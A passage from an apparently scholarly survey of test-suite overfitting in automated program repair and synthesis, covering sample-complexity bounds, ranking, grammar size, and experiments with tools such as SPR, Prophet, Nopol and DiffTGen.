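Real tools don't search in random order. If a tool is more likely to try some candidates than others, the counts c and k must be replaced by the probabilities of drawing a correct patch and a wrong one that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models that write new solutions until one passes the tests. If a model writes a correct solution 20% of the time and a wrong one that passes 10% of the time, the solution it ends up with is correct two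 times in three, no matter how many attempts it gets, so a stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt will always do better.

Stroebl and colleagues checked this on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted solutions with the original tests and judged them with much larger suites. Passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they also penalized accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. Later attempts mostly add solutions to the harder tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. The limit applies to repeated independent attempts by the same model against the same tests. The calculation doesn't cover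 a model that reads the failure messages and revises its code, because each revision comes from a different distribution.

### How many random tests are enough?

Learning theory has a standard guarantee for any method that fits all its examples (here, the tests). The guarantee holds if the tests are drawn independently at random from the same distribution as the inputs the program will later receive.

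1. Call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It passes one random test with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. Let |H| be the number of programs that the tool can produce. At most |H| of them are bad, so the probability that any bad program passes all m tests is at most |H| e^(−εm).
3. Choose a tolerable risk δ, require |H| e^(−εm) ≤ δ, and solve for m.

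The result is

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million programs and ε = δ = 0.05, this is (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.05, which rounds up to 337 tests. With at least 95% probability, every program among the million that passes all 337 tests is right on at least 95% of inputs. The order of search no longer matters, because the guarantee covers whichever passing program the tool returns.

The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of programs, so that even a trillion programs would need only 613 tests. It grows much faster as the tolerated error falls. Lowering that error from one input in twenty to one in a million instead raises the number of tests to about 17 million, and even then the program may still be wrong on some inputs.

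Search spaces in practice are also far larger than a trillion. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* that a 128-character alphabet gives about 1.2 × 10²¹ ten-character strings. The formula requires 1,031 tests for a search space of that size and about 97,000 for strings of a thousand characters, the length of a fairly short function. GenProg's whole benchmark of large C programs had about 10,000 tests.

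The assumption that tests are chosen at random also fails. Programmers pick typical cases and edge cases, and often add a test because of a particular bug. One well-placed test at a boundary may be as useful as hundreds of random ones, but the formula's guarantee doesn't cover tests chosen this way.

The derivation also requires the set of programs to be fixed before anyone draws the tests, which is a problem for repair. A repair tool edits a program that its developers have already adjusted until it passed nearly all of its tests. Small variants of that program will tend to pass most of those tests too, whether or not they are correct elsewhere, so these passes are weaker evidence than the same number of passes on fresh tests.

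Finally, the guarantee covers only what the tests check, so it is no help against a weak proxy such as an exit code.

The formula describes the worst case, and a search that tries sensible programs early can do much better. Singhal and colleagues had a language model propose programs for tasks such as recognising prime numbers, then ran each program and kept the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. This often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples. Recognising primes is a favourable task for a language model, though, because textbooks contain many primality tests. An unusual rule in a company's billing code would be harder to guess.

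### Ranking the programs that fit

Preferring short programs is the oldest way to put sensible candidates first, and the bound helps explain why it works. Suppose the correct program takes 40 bits to write down. At most 2⁴⁰ programs are that short or shorter. A tool that returns the smallest passing program always returns one of these, so about 615 random tests are enough for 5% error and 5% risk, even if the language allows programs of any length.

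Ji, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification*, study this for programming by example, in which a tool infers a program from pairs of inputs and outputs. Because finding the smallest passing program is often too slow, they use a looser condition from learning theory. The returned program may be somewhat larger than the correct one, but its size must grow more slowly than the number of examples. A lookup table breaks this condition because it needs a new entry for every example. They prove that always returning the smallest passing program meets the condition and that returning a random passing program does not.

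A tool that prefers small expressions can still build a lookup table of the examples. Eusolver, one of the leading tools at the time, finds small expressions that each fit some of the examples and joins them with `if` statements. Suppose the correct program is x + 1 and the language contains the constants 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each constant is shorter than x + 1, so Eusolver covers every example with its own constant and never reaches the correct expression.

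Ji and colleagues also tested the solver CVC4 on a function that returns the largest of three numbers. Given 300 random examples, CVC4 produced a program that passed them all but was wrong on more than 97% of random inputs. Their own tool, PolyGen, needed 12.2 examples on average to get the function exactly right.

GenProg's harmful deletions were also short, but the guarantee for short programs holds only with enough random tests. The toy patch `return b` passed three hand-picked tests, but it is wrong on about half of random input pairs, so ten random tests would almost certainly reveal the error.

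FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, shows how ranking works with very few examples. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and FlashFill infers a program and fills in the rest of the column. Suppose the first row contains "Ada Lovelace" and the user types "Lovelace". Many programs fit that example:

| Program | Ada Lovelace | Alan Turing | Ludwig van Beethoven |
|---|---|---|---|
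| Always write "Lovelace" | Lovelace | Lovelace | Lovelace |
| Take the last eight characters | Lovelace | n Turing | eethoven |
| Take everything after the first space | Lovelace | Turing | van Beethoven |
| Take everything after the last space | Lovelace | Turing | Beethoven |

The top program is arguably the simplest, since it doesn't read the input. A useful ranking therefore has to penalise long constants and fixed positions, and favour landmarks such as spaces. How to handle Beethoven still depends on what the user wants.

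Ji and colleagues trace the preference for the simplest program in such systems to Sumit Gulwani's 2011 work, on which FlashFill is based. Later systems instead use models trained on earlier tasks to estimate which programs are likely. How well these models work depends on the domain. Text contains visible clues, such as a surname that appears in both the input and the output, while a table of integers has far fewer. A learned model that guided Eusolver's search gave only limited help on integer problems.

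Ranking changes which program comes first but doesn't remove any wrong ones. In the earlier calculation, a good ranking could put one of the 2 correct patches ahead of all 200 wrong ones, and a bad ranking could do worse than chance. FlashFill also has a user who can see "van Beethoven" in the column and correct it, which gives FlashFill another example, while a repair tool that runs unattended gets no correction.

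### Counterexamples and the size of the grammar

Counterexample-guided synthesis, which Błądek combined with genetic programming, uses a formal specification to check candidate programs automatically. A learner proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and a verifier either proves that the program meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its examples.

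Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers. The learner might first try `return a`, and the verifier returns the counterexample (2, 5), for which the correct output is 5. The learner then tries `return b`, and the verifier returns (7, 3), for which the correct output is 7. The learner next tries "if a > b return a, otherwise return b", and the verifier proves it correct. Two examples were enough here, and finding the input that exposes `return b` didn't depend on luck because the verifier supplied it.

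In this loop, overfitting wastes time but doesn't lead to a wrong final program. Ji and colleagues contrast it with settings, such as program repair, where the source of examples can't verify a program. In those settings, a wrong program that fits the examples can become the final result.

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) ask in *Overfitting in Synthesis* how the loop depends on the grammar, the set of rules that defines which programs the learner may write. They define the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. Their main theorem is that enlarging a grammar never reduces this number for a given set of examples, because every wrong program in the smaller grammar that fits the examples is also in the larger one.

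In the notation used for repair, the theorem concerns only k. A richer grammar may also contain more correct programs, so c/(c + k) can rise or fall. GenProg could not repair a toy function that returns the larger of two numbers because its search space contained no `>`. Adding comparisons to that space would add wrong patches, but also the first correct one.

A second theorem applies to any learner that always makes the same choices. If the grammar can express enough different functions, there is a solvable problem that the learner can't solve with m examples. The proof is by counting. The learner makes one proposal for each possible sequence of up to m counterexamples, so when the functions outnumber the sequences, there are functions it never proposes. Another learner might propose one of those functions immediately. Every such learner therefore has built-in preferences that suit some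 problems better than others.

To see whether this matters in practice, Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six grammars, ranging from simple equalities to general integer arithmetic. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true every time the loop repeats and helps to prove the program correct. Every tool failed with a richer grammar on some problems it had solved with a poorer one. For example, CVC4 failed on 21 problems when the grammar allowed multiplication by constants, although it could solve them without it.

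A larger grammar also takes longer to search, so failures alone don't demonstrate overfitting. The researchers therefore counted the rounds of the loop in one tool, LoopInvGen, and compared successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. The richer grammar slowed the tool in 65% of the comparisons. Of these slower runs, 27% needed more rounds, which indicates overfitting, while 67% needed the same number but took longer on each. The comparison left out failed runs, where overfitting may have been more common.

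Both effects appear in one problem, which LoopInvGen solved in 0.32 seconds and 19 rounds with a grammar of simple inequalities. With a second grammar that also allowed sums and multiplication by constants, it took 2.48 seconds and 57 rounds. With a third that allowed general arithmetic, it took 68 seconds and 88 rounds to reach the same answer as with the second. From the second grammar to the third, the number of rounds rose by about half but the time rose 27-fold, so most of the extra time came from longer rounds.

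Their remedy is to search several grammars together. The simple version runs a copy of the tool on each grammar and takes the first solution that any copy finds. With this change, the tools tended to fail less often as the grammar grew. But six copies can take six times as much computing, so the researchers also built hybrid enumeration, which runs as a single search. It orders candidates by both their length and the richness of the grammar they need, so when two expressions are equally long, it tries the one from the simpler grammar first. On the problems from a 2018 competition, LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the version that had won the competition solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

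Taking the first solution is safe here because a verifier has approved it. A repair tool that searched several spaces at once and took the first patch to pass its tests might well return a deletion from the smallest space. Padhi and colleagues exclude programming by example from their definition because the examples are the whole specification, so any program that fits them counts as correct. But they cite a system for spreadsheets that searched gradually richer grammars and needed fewer examples to generalise, so the idea may still help for ranking programs.

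### Does overfitting follow from undecidability?

A more sweeping argument appeared in April 2026 in the track for new ideas at the International Conference on Software Engineering. Al-Bataineh (2026), in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, claims that overfitting is a theoretical boundary rather than an engineering problem. A question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. The argument has four steps:

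1. A patch is correct if the patched program meets its specification on every input.
2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Meeting a specification is normally such a property.
3. Every automatic check on patches is therefore incomplete.
4. Overfitting patches are therefore unavoidable.

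Rice's theorem rules out a check that, across all programs, never accepts a wrong patch and never rejects a correct one, but it doesn't force a tool to accept wrong patches. A tool that accepts a patch only when a sound verifier has proved it correct will never accept a wrong one, provided the specification is right. It will sometimes reject a correct patch because the proof fails. The theorem also doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, such as the Java repairs that Nilizadeh and colleagues verified.

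Overfitting also occurs when correctness is decidable. Padhi and colleagues prove that if a grammar can express more than C(|X|, m) × |Y|ᵐ functions from a finite set of inputs X to a finite set of outputs Y, then for some problem, whichever m examples are given, the grammar can express a wrong function that fits them all. For ten inputs, true-or-false outputs and three examples, the threshold is 960, and a grammar that can express all 1,024 functions exceeds it. A computer could easily check any of those functions on all ten inputs, so the overfitting comes from having only three examples.

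Al-Bataineh illustrates the argument with a short function that has two faults. One is a loop that halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this loop stops for every starting value, and a tool for proving termination returned "unknown". The loop is a fair example of how hard verification is, but an unsolved problem about one loop is not the same as undecidability.

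The other fault is that the function returns 0 for negative inputs when it should reject them. One of the two tests in the example expects 0 for the input −5, so the suite requires the faulty behaviour. Al-Bataineh uses Rice's theorem to argue that tests can't reveal what the programmer intended. But the theorem is about checking a stated property, and if nobody has stated the intended behaviour, even a perfect decision procedure would have nothing to check.

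The argument shows that no repair system can have a perfect automatic check for arbitrary programs. It does not explain why changing only the solver in Angelix changed the overfitting rate so much. In practice, missing specifications and computing time are usually the more immediate obstacles. A function of two 32-bit integers has a finite number of inputs, so exhaustive testing could determine whether it is correct if every run finishes within a known time. At a billion tests per second, this would take about 585 years.

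Al-Bataineh calls overfitting "a structural outcome rather than an incidental defect", but the conference slides are more moderate. They list finite inputs, bounded verification and code without loops as cases where tools can eliminate overfitting, and they disclaim the view that overfitting can't be reduced. They also rightly note that when a study labels a patch "correct", it has usually relied on an incomplete check, as Zemín and colleagues had shown for held-out tests.

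The slides propose that tools report an overfitting risk, defined as the proportion of possible inputs that remain unverified. This measure could be informative for a proof that covers whole ranges of inputs, but it is nearly useless for a test suite. If a function takes two 32-bit integers, any ordinary suite leaves the risk at practically 100%. Adding the test (7, 3) to the three-test suite for the larger of two numbers would show that `return b` is wrong, but it would lower the reported risk by one part in 18 billion billion, the same as a test that exposed nothing.

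## Experiments that change how the repair search works

The odds that a repair tool's first passing patch is correct depend on how many correct patches its search space contains and how many wrong patches in that space also pass the tests. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted both kinds for SPR and Prophet, two tools they had built.

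SPR and Prophet generate the same patches but try them in a different order. Many of the patches add or change a condition, and others replace a variable, constant or function call with another. Long and Rinard used 69 of the 105 defects in GenProg's benchmark, leaving out the 36 that were deliberate changes rather than bugs. They built 16 search spaces for each defect by varying how many of the most suspicious statements the tools could edit (100, 200, 300 or 2,000), whether the tools had more conditions to choose from, and whether they had more replacement values. For 24 defects, at least one space contained a correct patch. They ran both tools on those defects for up to 12 hours per run and collected every patch that passed the tests, not only the first.

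The other 45 defects had no correct patch in any search space, and no defect had more than four correct patches. In the standard space (200 statements, no extras), Prophet found 18 correct patches among 285 plausible ones for PHP, or about one in 16. For the other programs, it found 7 among 2,564, or about one in 366. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the other programs have at most 773 each.

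The researchers were judging patches from their own tools. All the correct patches they found matched the developers' fixes, so they may have missed some that solved the problem another way, but a few more would hardly change the results outside PHP.

### Why larger spaces lost correct repairs

The table shows Prophet's results on six of the search spaces. The last two columns count only defects with a correct patch in the space.

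| Statements edited | Extra options | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | No passing patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 | none | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 | more conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 300 | none | 19 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | none | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 | more conditions and values | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

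With 200 statements, the wider choice of conditions made no additional defects repairable, but it raised the number of plausible patches outside PHP from 2,564 to 10,968. Prophet then lost four of its 15 correct repairs, each time because a wrong patch passed the tests before the correct one. Padhi and colleagues' theorem about richer grammars describes this risk.

Searching for edits across 2,000 statements also took time. In the largest search space, Prophet found no patch within 12 hours for seven defects that had a correct one. Wrong patches that pass the tests add to the delay even when a tool keeps searching, because it has to run the whole suite on each of them, while it can drop most candidates at the first failed test.

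Shrinking the search space to 100 statements didn't help either, because it excluded the correct patches for three defects. The best size was somewhere in between, but a developer with a new bug can't know what it is.

### Why GenProg's fitness score gives little guidance

GenProg's fitness score was meant to lead the search towards rare correct patches, but it gives little guidance when only one test fails, as is usual in the benchmark. Suppose a program passes 100 tests worth one point each and fails one test worth two points, the relative weights in the 2012 systematic study. The unpatched program scores 100 and a full repair scores 102. If the repair needs two edits, a candidate with only one of them will usually still fail that test and so score at most 100, the same as an edit that does nothing.

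The only score in between is 101, which a candidate gets when it passes the originally failing test but breaks exactly one other test. A crude deletion can get this score as easily as a half-finished repair.

Long and Rinard argue that a search no better than random is very unlikely to consistently find correct patches unless the tests are very strong, because far more wrong patches than correct ones pass the tests.

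### SPR's staged conditions

SPR first ranks the program's statements, favouring those that many failing tests and few passing tests execute. It then applies templates that can tighten an existing condition with "and", loosen it with "or", put a statement under a new condition, or insert a `return` or a jump that runs only under a new condition. Trying every possible condition in every place would take too long, so SPR works in two stages.

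1. It inserts a placeholder for the new condition and looks for a sequence of true and false values that would make every test pass. If it finds none, it skips all the conditions it could have tried there.
2. If it finds one, it constructs real conditions and tests the resulting patches. Each condition checks whether a variable equals, or does not equal, a value that the variable took when the failing tests ran.

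In the toy function that should return the larger of a and b, the faulty line is `if a != b: return a`. SPR could change it to `if a != b and P: return a`, where P is the placeholder. The tests (2, 5) and (1, 9) pass only if P is false for both, and P makes no difference for (4, 4). None of SPR's standard conditions is false for both (2, 5) and (1, 9). For example, `a == 2` is true for (2, 5), and `a != 2` is true for (1, 9).

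The wider choice of conditions in Long and Rinard's experiment adds `<`, `>` and comparisons between variables, so it includes the correct condition, `a > b`. It also includes five wrong conditions that pass because they too are false for both inputs: `a == b`, `a > 2`, `a < 1`, `b < 5` and `b > 9`. A fourth test, (7, 3), would eliminate three of these but leave `a > 2` and `b < 5`.

SPR's first passing patch in its standard search space was correct for 11 of the 69 defects. GenProg and RSRepair each correctly fixed one of these defects, and AE and Kali each correctly fixed two. Much of SPR's advantage comes from having correct patches in its search space. SPR also follows a hand-written order that tries changes to existing conditions first, so the comparison doesn't show how much the two stages contribute on their own.

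### Prophet's ranking learned from human patches

Prophet searches the same space of patches as SPR, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the order in which candidates are tested. Long and Rinard trained Prophet on correct patches written by human developers. For each patch, Prophet records features that describe how the patch changes the program given the surrounding code, and what roles the values it uses play in the original program and in the patch. Training chooses a weight for each feature so that the developers' patches are as probable as possible. Prophet then uses the weights to estimate how likely each candidate is to be correct, and tests the most likely ones first.

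With this order, Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 defects instead of 11. Long and Rinard also calculated what would happen if a developer read up to ten passing patches per defect, stopping at the first correct one. For the programs other than PHP, the developer would find correct patches for five defects after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order. With the same patches in random order, the developer would find correct patches for 2.1 defects on average, after reading 76. For PHP, the developer would find correct patches for 11 defects with Prophet's order and 10.4 with a random order.

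The ranking thus mattered much more where the tests were weak. Long and Rinard conclude that tools must use information other than the test suite to find correct patches reliably. That fits the results for programs with few tests, but for PHP the tests had already ruled out most of the incorrect patches. The benefit of training also disappeared in the largest search space, where Prophet found a correct patch first for six defects and SPR, which uses hand-written rules, did so for seven.

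ClearView, an earlier tool that Long and Rinard discuss, gets its extra information by monitoring normal runs of a program. It learns conditions that always hold in those runs, such as a length never being negative. When an attack makes the program crash or write outside its memory, ClearView finds a nearby condition that the attack violated and generates patches that enforce it. In an exercise with a team of attackers, it made nine of ten attacks on the Firefox browser fail and kept Firefox running, which is a lower standard than a correct patch. Eight of the nine needed at most three candidate patches. The ninth needed three patches in sequence because the first two each exposed another defect.

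### Forbidding suspicious edits

Ranking candidate patches can move a harmful deletion down the list but leaves it in the search space. *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) instead forbids certain kinds of edit, such as deleting a check. Earlier work had suggested templates of allowed edits, drawn from human patches, but Tan and colleagues worried that these would restrict the search too much and limit repairs to a few forms. Their prohibitions are general enough to work with existing tools, and they added them to both GenProg and SPR. They report that the resulting patches more often changed the right lines or functions and deleted less functionality, and that the tools mostly found patches faster.

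A rule against deleting checks would have blocked the libtiff and fbc patches that reopened buffer overflows. Without exceptions, it would also have blocked one of GenProg's few successes, which correctly fixed a PHP defect by removing an obsolete check. The rules therefore have to block the kinds of deletion that are usually harmful and allow those that are often correct, and they will sometimes be wrong.

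*Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* (2020) describes a similar experiment with jGenProg2, a Java version of GenProg. The prohibitions cut the number of plausible patches for 14 bugs from 67 to 29 and the average repair time by 22.6%. The drop in plausible patches is an improvement only if the correct ones are kept, which these figures don't measure.

### Preferring small changes

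Repair tools that use constraint solving can also shape the search by adding optional constraints to the required ones. In DirectFix, the solver must satisfy hard constraints, which come from the tests, and as many soft constraints as possible, each of which keeps some part of the original program. The resulting patch passes the tests with as little change as possible. According to *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, the purpose was to make patches easier for people to read.

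Small changes can still overfit. In the toy function, replacing `!=` with `>` gives the correct program, while replacing `return a` with `return b` gives a function that always returns b. Both edits change one symbol and pass the three tests, so preferring the smallest change doesn't rule out the wrong one.

Angelix applies the approach to larger programs by using a more compact set of constraints. With its own solver, which looks for an expression close to the original, Angelix overfitted less often on the Codeflaws programs than it did with CVC4 or Enumerative. Staying close to the original expression may be part of the reason, but the solvers differ in other ways too.

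S3 uses syntax-guided synthesis, in which a grammar defines the expressions that the search may try. It enumerates expressions in a small language designed to restrict the possible patches, then ranks the ones that fit the tests. The restriction should reduce the number of wrong patches, as long as the language can still express the right one. CVC4 and Enumerative are general tools for syntax-guided synthesis, so their results with Angelix suggest that a grammar isn't enough without a good ranking.

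### Incomplete fixes and regressions

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting, which can occur in the same patch. In incomplete fixing, the patch corrects the program's behavior on only some of the inputs that the bug affected. In regression introduction, the patch breaks the program's behavior on inputs that it used to handle correctly.

In the toy case, `return b` corrects every pair where b is larger and breaks every pair where a is larger, so it is purely a regression. A patch that gave the right answers for (2, 5) and (1, 9) and otherwise ran the faulty code would be purely an incomplete fix.

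To see how common each kind is, the researchers ran Nopol on the same 224 Java bugs that Martinez and colleagues had used, and it patched 42. They judged the patches with EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests for Java code, and ran the developers' fixed version to correct any wrong expected outputs. The tests exposed 26 of the patches as overfitting: 13 fixed the bug incompletely and 19 introduced regressions, with six doing both. Manual inspection found that only two of the other 16 patches were correct, so the generated tests had missed 14 wrong ones.

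The tests also failed on three of the five Nopol patches that Martinez and colleagues had judged correct by reading them. Two of the researchers then checked those three patches by hand and concluded they were wrong.

### How generated tests can preserve a bug

The paper mainly proposes UnsatGuided, which adds generated tests to the constraints Nopol must satisfy. During a real repair there is no fixed version to supply the right outputs, so EvoSuite records the current program's output as the expected result. The test protects existing behaviour if that output is correct, but if the bug made it wrong, it requires the repaired program to keep returning the wrong output.

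The paper illustrates this with a small function f. It should return x + 1 when x is from 1 to 7, and x − 1 otherwise, but a faulty condition makes it return x − 1 for 5, 6 and 7. The developers' tests require f(0) = −1, f(1) = 2, f(7) = 8 and f(10) = 9. A solver might propose the condition `x > 0 and x < 10`, which passes these tests and corrects all three inputs but makes f wrongly return x + 1 for 8 and 9.

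Suppose EvoSuite now generates the test f(8) = 7. This output is correct, and the test forces the solver to find the correct condition, `x > 0 and x < 8`. If EvoSuite instead generates f(5) = 4, the test requires the buggy output. In this example the solver can only join comparisons with "and", so any condition that is true for 1 and 7 is also true for 5, and no patch can pass both this test and the developers' tests. UnsatGuided uses such contradictions to detect bad tests.

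1. Run Nopol with the developers' tests, and note the patch and the time it took.
2. Generate tests for the files that the patch changes.
3. Add one generated test and run Nopol again, for at most twice the original time.
4. If Nopol finds a patch, keep the test and the new patch. If it doesn't, discard the test. Return to step 3 until there are no tests left.

A bad test causes a contradiction only if the developers' tests already determine the right behaviour for inputs like its own. Suppose the developers had written f(6) = 7 and f(8) = 7 instead of the tests for 7 and 10. Both `x < 7` and the correct `x < 8` would then pass as the upper limit. If EvoSuite generates f(7) = 6, which records the bug, Nopol can satisfy it by choosing `x < 7`. UnsatGuided therefore keeps the test, and the correct patch then fails.

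UnsatGuided helped with only one kind of overfitting, regressions. It reduced them for 16 of the 19 patches that had them, and removed every observed regression for six. Among the 13 incomplete fixes, two improved, two got worse and nine stayed the same. The researchers measured improvement by the number of generated tests that a patch failed. The tests that guided the repair came from the same generator, so the gains on independent tests could be smaller.

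Reducing regressions rarely made a wrong patch correct. Nopol's two correct patches remained correct, and only one of the wrong patches the researchers inspected became correct. In that case, the condition `fa * fb >= 0` should have been `fa * fb > 0`. Nopol had put the whole check under the condition `fa * fb < 0`, so the check could never succeed. With the generated tests, Nopol instead put it under `fa * fb != 0`. This excludes only a zero product, so the patch is equivalent to the developers' fix.

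An earlier version of the study, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017), concluded that generated tests can change a patch but aren't effective at making an incorrect one correct. One success among some 40 wrong patches is largely consistent with that conclusion.

Yu and colleagues also describe MinImpact, for tools that can list many passing patches. It runs the generated tests on each patch and returns the one that fails the fewest. It can't reject every patch that fails a test, because a correct patch has to fail the tests that record the bug. MinImpact should help against regressions, but it tends to favour incomplete fixes, because a patch that corrects the program's behaviour on one input fails fewer of those tests than a patch that corrects it on all the affected inputs.

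### Filtering patches and changing the search

Opad, a 2017 tool, checks patches without needing expected outputs. It runs the patched program on many automatically generated inputs and rejects the patch if the program crashes or misuses memory. This should catch a patch that removes a necessary overflow check, if one of the inputs triggers the overflow, but it can't catch `return b`, which gives wrong answers without crashing.

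*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate patches, compares two of Opad's results. Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%), but building it into SPR led to only one more correctly repaired bug.

Rejecting a wrong patch produces a repair only if the tool then finds a correct one. Long and Rinard let the tools continue after the first passing patch, so their data show how many repairs a perfect filter could have added. Their largest search space has 2,000 statements and both extras.

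| Tool and space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found within 12 hours | Correct patch found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, standard | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 9 | 7 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 10 | 6 |

A filter that instantly rejected every wrong patch and no correct ones would have raised the number of defects SPR fixed correctly from 11 to 16 in the standard space. In the largest space, SPR would still have had no correct patch for 15 of the 24 defects, because it never reached one in time. A filter that misses a quarter of the wrong patches would help less. If 300 wrong patches pass the tests for a defect, 75 would still compete with the correct one.

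A filter can also reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues mention a valid patch in the Opad study that fixed the intended bug but triggered an unrelated defect already in the program. In such a case, a memory check correctly reports an error, even though the patch did not introduce the defect.

The same extra tests can have different effects depending on when a repair tool uses them. If the list of candidate patches is fixed and the tests always give the same results, adding tests can only shrink the set of patches that pass. If the tool searches again with the extra tests, it may find different patches, better or worse, and it has less time to search because running those tests takes time.

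UnsatGuided can take much longer than Nopol alone because it runs Nopol again for every generated test. The average repair took an hour or less for 28 of the 42 bugs, but for one bug it took 24 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for Nopol alone. Angelix had a similar problem in the experiments by Zemín and colleagues, where it often ran out of time with the largest test suites. Running the additional tests only on patches that Angelix had already found would not have slowed its search, but it could not have led Angelix to new correct patches.

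## Checking finished patches by generating tests and comparing runs

Opad can't detect wrong outputs because it has no way to tell them from right ones on inputs the developers never tested. Researchers who study old bugs can get the right outputs by running the program with the reference patch, the fix written by the project's developers. A bug that is still open has no reference patch, so some tools instead assess a patch by how it changes the program's path through the code.

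These methods check patches that a repair tool has already produced, whereas UnsatGuided adds generated tests to the search. One wrong output is enough to reject a patch.

### Looking for inputs where the patch changes the output

Xin and Reiss (2017) introduced DiffTGen in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*. DiffTGen uses differential testing, which here means running the faulty program and the patched one on the same inputs and looking for different behaviour.

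1. DiffTGen adds a marker to the patched program at a point that execution reaches only if the two versions would behave differently from there on.
2. The test generator EvoSuite searches for inputs that reach the marker. DiffTGen runs both versions on each of these inputs and keeps the ones that give different outputs.
3. An oracle decides which output is right. If the patched program's output is wrong, the patch overfits, and DiffTGen turns the input and the right output into a new test.

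Xin and Reiss used the developers' fixed version as the oracle. In ordinary use, a person would have to decide.

One of their examples is a Java function that converts words to true or false. It should return true for words such as "yes" and "true", in any mixture of capitals, and false for anything it doesn't recognise. In shortened form, the faulty version works like this:

```
if the word has 3 letters:
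    if it starts with y: return whether the rest is "es"
    if it starts with Y: return whether the rest is "es"
if the word has 3 or 4 letters:
    if it starts with t: return whether the rest is "rue"
    if it starts with T: return whether the rest is "rue"
return false
```

A three-letter word that doesn't start with "y" falls through to the code for four-letter words. Given "tru", the function then tries to read a fourth letter that isn't there and crashes. The developers fixed this by adding `return false` at the end of the three-letter block. Nopol instead replaced the check for a capital "Y" with a condition that is always true at that point. The patched function no longer crashes on "tru", but it returns true for any three-letter word ending in "es".

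EvoSuite found the input "@es". The faulty program and the developers' version both return false for it, but the patched program returns true, so the patch has broken something that used to work. DiffTGen took about 3.8 minutes to produce this test. A person could also have judged this input easily without understanding the patch.

Xin and Reiss ran DiffTGen on 89 patches from four repair tools. They considered 79 of the patches likely to be overfitting. DiffTGen found tests that exposed 39 of these as overfitting and left the other 40 unresolved.

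DiffTGen considers only inputs for which the patch changes the output. If a patch corrects the program on some inputs and leaves its output unchanged on all others, DiffTGen does not check the remaining wrong outputs against the oracle. It can therefore expose a regression, but it can expose an incomplete fix only if the patch replaces one wrong output with another.

### Random tests from the developers' fix

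Comparing the patch directly with the developers' version removes this blind spot. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* evaluates this method on 638 patches that 14 repair tools produced for 117 bugs in Defects4J.

1. Run two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, on the developers' fixed version, 30 times each with different random seeds. The generators record what the fixed version does as the expected behaviour.
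2. Run every test three times on the fixed version and discard any that fails. Such tests are flaky, meaning that their result can vary from run to run.
3. Run the remaining tests on the patched program. If any test fails, label the patch as overfitting.

Because the tests come from the fixed version, they don't record the bug as expected behaviour, as some of UnsatGuided's did.

The researchers who built the repair tools had labelled 381 of the patches as overfitting. The 4.5 million generated tests exposed 274 of them (72%). EvoSuite's tests exposed 248 and Randoop's 118, with a large overlap. DiffTGen exposed 143 of the same 381. The paper reports a 190% improvement over DiffTGen, but 274 is 92% more than 143.

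Part of the difference comes from what the methods check. DiffTGen compares output values, so it has nothing to compare when a patched program runs out of memory, while the random tests also detect missing or unexpected errors. But EvoSuite had 100 seconds per run instead of DiffTGen's 60, and the methods choose their inputs differently. Wu and colleagues point out that the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

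The tests did much worse on one project, the Closure compiler, where they exposed only 9 of 37 overfitting patches. Its functions need complicated inputs and are often private, so the generated tests reached little of the code.

### Wrong labels and false alarms

The same experiment included 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Of these, 160 were identical to the developers' fix apart from formatting and comments, and no test failed on any of them. People reading the code had judged the other 97 equivalent to the fix, but tests failed on 16 of them.

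Ten of the 16 patches were wrong, and the people who had labelled them agreed once they saw the failing tests. Two of the wrong patches came from a tool called CapGen. They inserted the same statement as the developers had, but just before an `if` instead of inside it, and ten of the generated inputs made the patched program run out of memory. That failure would be hard to predict by reading the patch. Four of the ten wrong patches were among the 11 that Martinez and colleagues had judged correct in their study of Java repair.

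Researchers also disagree about individual patches. Three tools produced the same patch for a bug in a charting library. One team labelled it correct, another overfitting and the third unknown. After an email exchange, the second and third teams agreed that it was correct.

The other six alarms were false:

- One test set an accuracy threshold to about −1,397. The program compares this threshold with absolute values, so a negative one makes no sense, but nothing in the code told EvoSuite so.
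- Two patches raised the right error from a different function than the developers' version did.
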